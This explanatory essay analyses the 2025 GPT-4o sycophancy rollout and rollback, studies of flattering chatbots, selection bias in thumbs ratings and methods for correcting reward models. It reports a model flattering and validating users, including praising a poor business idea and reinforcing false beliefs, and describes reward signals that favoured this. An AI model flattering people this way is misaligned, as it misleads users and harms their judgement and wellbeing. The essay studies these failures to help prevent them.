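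The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

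Changes could pass separate tests and still fail together. Suppose the main reward signal takes 3 points off a flattering reply, and each of two changes adds 2 points to it. Either change alone leaves the flattering reply 1 point behind a plain one, so training discourages it, but both together put it 1 point ahead, so training encourages it. To find out how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to train a version with every combination of the changes, or eight versions for three changes. Neither account reports such a comparison, so the ratings are a likely contributor but not a proven sole cause.

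### What reporters and commentators added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, the best performer was a version called HH internally. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate the user. Three employees said that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

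The article is also more definite about the cause than OpenAI is. It reports that teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This may be right, but it is a reporter's summary of an internal investigation. OpenAI has published neither the investigation nor the return rates, so we can't tell how large HH's advantage was or how long the test ran.

Going back to an earlier version, GG, didn't remove the sycophancy. GG dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

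The AI newsletter Interconnects offers a more general explanation, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. This is an inference rather than a finding about HH, but it fits the confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. Someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant has a stake in the answer that a hired rater doesn't.

### When people approve of replies that don't help them

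If OpenAI assigned users to versions at random in the A/B test and counted everyone it assigned, HH caused the higher return rate. The mistake would then have been to treat more frequent visits as evidence that HH was better for people.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, described earlier, showed that people can give higher ratings to replies that benefit them less. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third experiment, in which 801 people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. People again rated the endorsement higher, but it left them 21% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the imagined disputes, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

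These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot as the comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions.

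Across sessions, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and felt better after using it. Yet by the end they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. Time spent with other people and general emotional well-being didn't change. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a neutral one. The harm to an average user over three weeks therefore seems modest, but a company that looked only at ratings after each session would have missed it.

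A longer test of the same ratings would not have helped, because people's sense that the sycophantic chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks instead of fading as a novelty effect would. Detecting the downside required asking people about something other than the chatbot.

Side-by-side choices have the same weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and choose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

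People also want something different from an AI when they think about it in advance. In another experiment, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would look for when discussing a personal problem. They considered understanding and validation much less important from an AI than from someone close to them, but valued practical information about equally from both. These ratings are closer to a considered preference than a choice made right after a flattering chat. A company could collect both kinds of judgement and look for replies where the two differ.

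*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take personal decisions out of their hands. The flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

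The exceptions help explain why. Some users had acted against their own values by sending messages that Claude wrote for them, and then said they regretted it. Their conversations got far fewer thumbs up than average, while conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief got more than average. People can mark down a harm they have noticed, but someone who has just come to believe a conspiracy theory is unaware of the harm.

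This evidence is observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were also rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary ones. Thumbs ratings could still reward the behaviour that causes these cases, and other preference data may not correct it. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to elicit this behaviour to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not change the rate of problem replies much.

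A company also can't assume that a version is good for people because they use it more. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how emotional use of ChatGPT relates to well-being, in part by following 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often.

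### When satisfied users of one version rate more often

Even if approval were the right goal, thumbs ratings might not measure it. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 users to each of two versions. Version A satisfies 600 of its users and version B satisfies 500. B's replies are chattier and full of compliments, so its satisfied users are more inclined to leave a rating.

| | Version A | Version B |
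|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 500 |
| Thumbs up | 2% of 600 = 12 | 6% of 500 = 30 |
| Dissatisfied users | 400 | 500 |
| Thumbs down | 5% of 400 = 20 | 5% of 500 = 25 |
| Thumbs up as a share of ratings | 37.5% | 54.5% |

The ratings produce the label "B beats A", although A satisfies more people. A short formula shows where the error enters. Write s for the share of users who are satisfied, u for the chance that a satisfied user rates and d for the chance that a dissatisfied user rates. Then

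thumbs up / thumbs down = [s / (1 − s)] × (u / d).

For A this is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and for B it is 1 × 1.2 = 1.2. The comparison would be correct if u/d were the same for both versions, however few people rated. It is wrong here because B changes u/d.

Randomising the versions doesn't prevent this, just as it didn't prevent bias when analysts counted only the users who stayed. Users read the response before deciding whether to rate it, and the version affects that decision, so the 32 people who rated A and the 55 who rated B aren't comparable groups.

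The experiment does support the narrower claim that B causes 18 more thumbs up and 5 more thumbs down per 1,000 users. The number of thumbs down per assigned user also ranks the versions correctly, because 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating in both. If B's charm also made dissatisfied users reluctant to complain, so that only 3% of them left a rating, B would get only 15 thumbs down and would look better than A on this measure too.

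Real rating rates are low enough for such differences to matter. *Reading Between the Lines (2025)* studied Cider Chat, an AI assistant for software developers. Users rated about 0.6% of its replies, and about 2% of conversations contained a rating. The researchers instead estimated satisfaction from the tone of each user's next message, which covered about 67% of conversations. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it still misses users who leave after one message, who may have got a perfect answer or given up.

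Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether selective ratings made HH look better than it was. If the reported return rates are right, selective ratings can't explain its whole advantage, because return rates also include users who never rate anything. But selective ratings could still have affected HH's training. A reward model trained on thumbs data learns only from users who press the button, so it may favour a style that gets happy users to rate more often over a style that makes more users happy.

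### Asking, modelling or setting limits

The most direct remedy is to ask a random sample of users whether the reply was good. For the example above, the sample-size rule used earlier for ads gives about 16 × 0.25 / 0.1² = 400 users per version, far fewer than the company already has. But some of the sampled users will ignore the question, and those who do may again differ between versions.

Bounds on the satisfaction rate show whether enough users answered to justify a label. In the original data for A, 12 users were satisfied, 20 were not, and 968 gave no rating. A's satisfaction rate would be 1.2% if all 968 were dissatisfied and 98% if all were satisfied. The range for B is 3% to 97.5%. These ranges hold regardless of which users chose to rate, and they overlap almost entirely, so the ratings alone don't justify a label.

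Now suppose the company asks everyone, and a share q of each group answers. 60% of A's answers are positive, compared with 50% of B's. In the worst case for A, all of A's users who don't answer are dissatisfied and all of B's are satisfied. A still has the higher share of satisfied users if 0.6q is greater than 0.5q + (1 − q), so q must be above 91%. Few apps could get that many users to answer, so most companies will have to make some assumption about the users who don't.

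A company could instead model who leaves a rating. If it knew the rates in the example, it could weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the user would leave one, as with search clicks. A's 12 thumbs up would count as 12/0.02 = 600 satisfied users and its 20 thumbs down as 20/0.05 = 400 dissatisfied ones. But the company doesn't know how many satisfied users stayed silent, so it can't calculate the 2% rate. It could estimate the chance of a rating from recorded features, such as the topic and the user's past behaviour, but this works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same features are equally likely to rate.

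The Heckman correction drops that requirement. It uses one equation for who responds and another for the outcome, and lets unrecorded factors affect both. *Living with AI Companions (2026)* applies it to a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, of whom 439 completed a second survey about a year later. The method relies heavily on assumptions about how the unrecorded factors are distributed, unless some variable affects whether people respond but not what they answer. A chatbot company can create such a variable by randomly varying how prominently it asks for a rating. If a more prominent request gets more people to rate but lowers the share of thumbs up, people who don't normally rate are probably less satisfied than those who do.

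### Reward models that allow for silence

Several projects in 2026 built similar corrections into reward model training. Wang and colleagues, whose work on clicks and copies came up earlier, train two models together, because a copy requires a user both to like a reply and to act on it. One model estimates the chance that a user likes a reply, and the other estimates the chance that a user acts on a reply they like.

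Suppose one reply is a piece of code, another is a joke, and 70% of users like each. Of those who like the code, 90% copy it, but only 10% of those who like the joke copy it. Among users who didn't copy the code, the share who liked it is 0.07/0.37, or 19%. Among those who didn't copy the joke, it is 0.63/0.93, or 68%. The method therefore treats not copying as fairly strong evidence that a user disliked the code, but as weak evidence that a user disliked the joke.

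Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets in which every reply already had a rating. They hid the negative ratings and some of the positive ones to imitate silent users. A reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings, and their method explained 31%, 52% and 79%. Removing either part of the correction weakened the method on the third dataset, where it explained 68% if it assumed that silent users were never satisfied, and 65% if it did not learn how the chance of acting varied between replies.

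These results show that the method can recover satisfaction when silence follows the assumed pattern, but real users may not follow it. As with clicks and search positions, the log alone can't separate the chance that a user likes a reply from the chance that a user who likes it copies it. A copy rate of 7% could mean that 70% of users like the reply and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 70% of those copy it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these hidden groups are correct. The method also treats every copy as a sign of real satisfaction, so it would not correct for flattery.

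*CausalRM (2026)* combines propensity weights with a loss that allows for mistaken feedback. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) focus on the mistakes and let the error rate vary from one reply to another. They note that these rates generally can't be estimated from noisy feedback alone, so their method adds a small set of trusted labels, for example from experts. It then adjusts the estimated error rates until the corrected feedback resembles the trusted labels on similar replies.

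The correction is simple once the error rates are known. Suppose that for one kind of reply, 10% of good replies get a thumbs down and 30% of bad ones get a thumbs up. If 54% of the ratings for that kind are positive, the share of good replies is (0.54 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 40%. Flattering replies presumably have a high rate of undeserved thumbs up, so the correction would discount their ratings more.

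In principle, trusted labels could also help with the gap between what users approve of and what benefits them, because the company chooses what the labels measure. For example, it could ask users a week later whether the advice had worked, and use their answers to correct a much larger set of instant ratings. But *CleanRM* corrects wrong feedback rather than missing feedback, so the company would still need to collect the trusted labels from a random sample.

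### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to the judgement of staff who try out the model, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers use a version before release. In its first statement, OpenAI had said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than instant ratings, though the three-week experiment suggests that satisfaction with the chatbot can stay high while something else in a user's life gets slightly worse.

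In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. The system card for GPT-5, released that month, reports that in early A/B tests sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users than with GPT-4o. These tests measured sycophancy directly rather than whether users liked the model, so they could detect the fault that the April tests had missed. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a later update, described in *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), and reports that replies falling short of its standards for people in distress dropped by 65% to 80%.

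OpenAI still trains on what users do. Knowt's *GPT-5 System Card*, a set of study notes on the technical report, lists three signals for training the component that routes each question to a model: users switching between models, how often users prefer each response, and measured correctness. Including correctness gives some protection against a model that pleases people with wrong answers.

The commercial pressure also remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Under that goal, a version like HH would again look attractive in an A/B test, and only the behavioural checks would give a reason to reject it.

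### Why companies still need user feedback

The episode also supports listening to users. OpenAI's standard tests had missed the sycophancy and its expert testers hadn't named it, but users identified it within days. Fortune (2025) reported that they posted many examples of over-eager praise on social media. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, when one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

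These complaints were no more representative than the thumbs ratings. They came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and most people may have liked HH, as those in the A/B test apparently did. But the complaints were still useful, because anyone could read the replies that users posted and see what was wrong with them. Sycophancy was already against OpenAI's own guidelines, so the examples showed that the model was breaking a rule, however many people minded.

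Users also bring problems that hired raters never see. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Raters working through prompts from before that change would have had little chance to judge such conversations. A thumbs down also helps reveal problems because, according to OpenAI, it usually means something went wrong. A company can use it to find conversations worth investigating without using it as a reward.

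Staff should also read some highly rated conversations. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The emails were an early warning, but the senders would probably have given those conversations a thumbs up.
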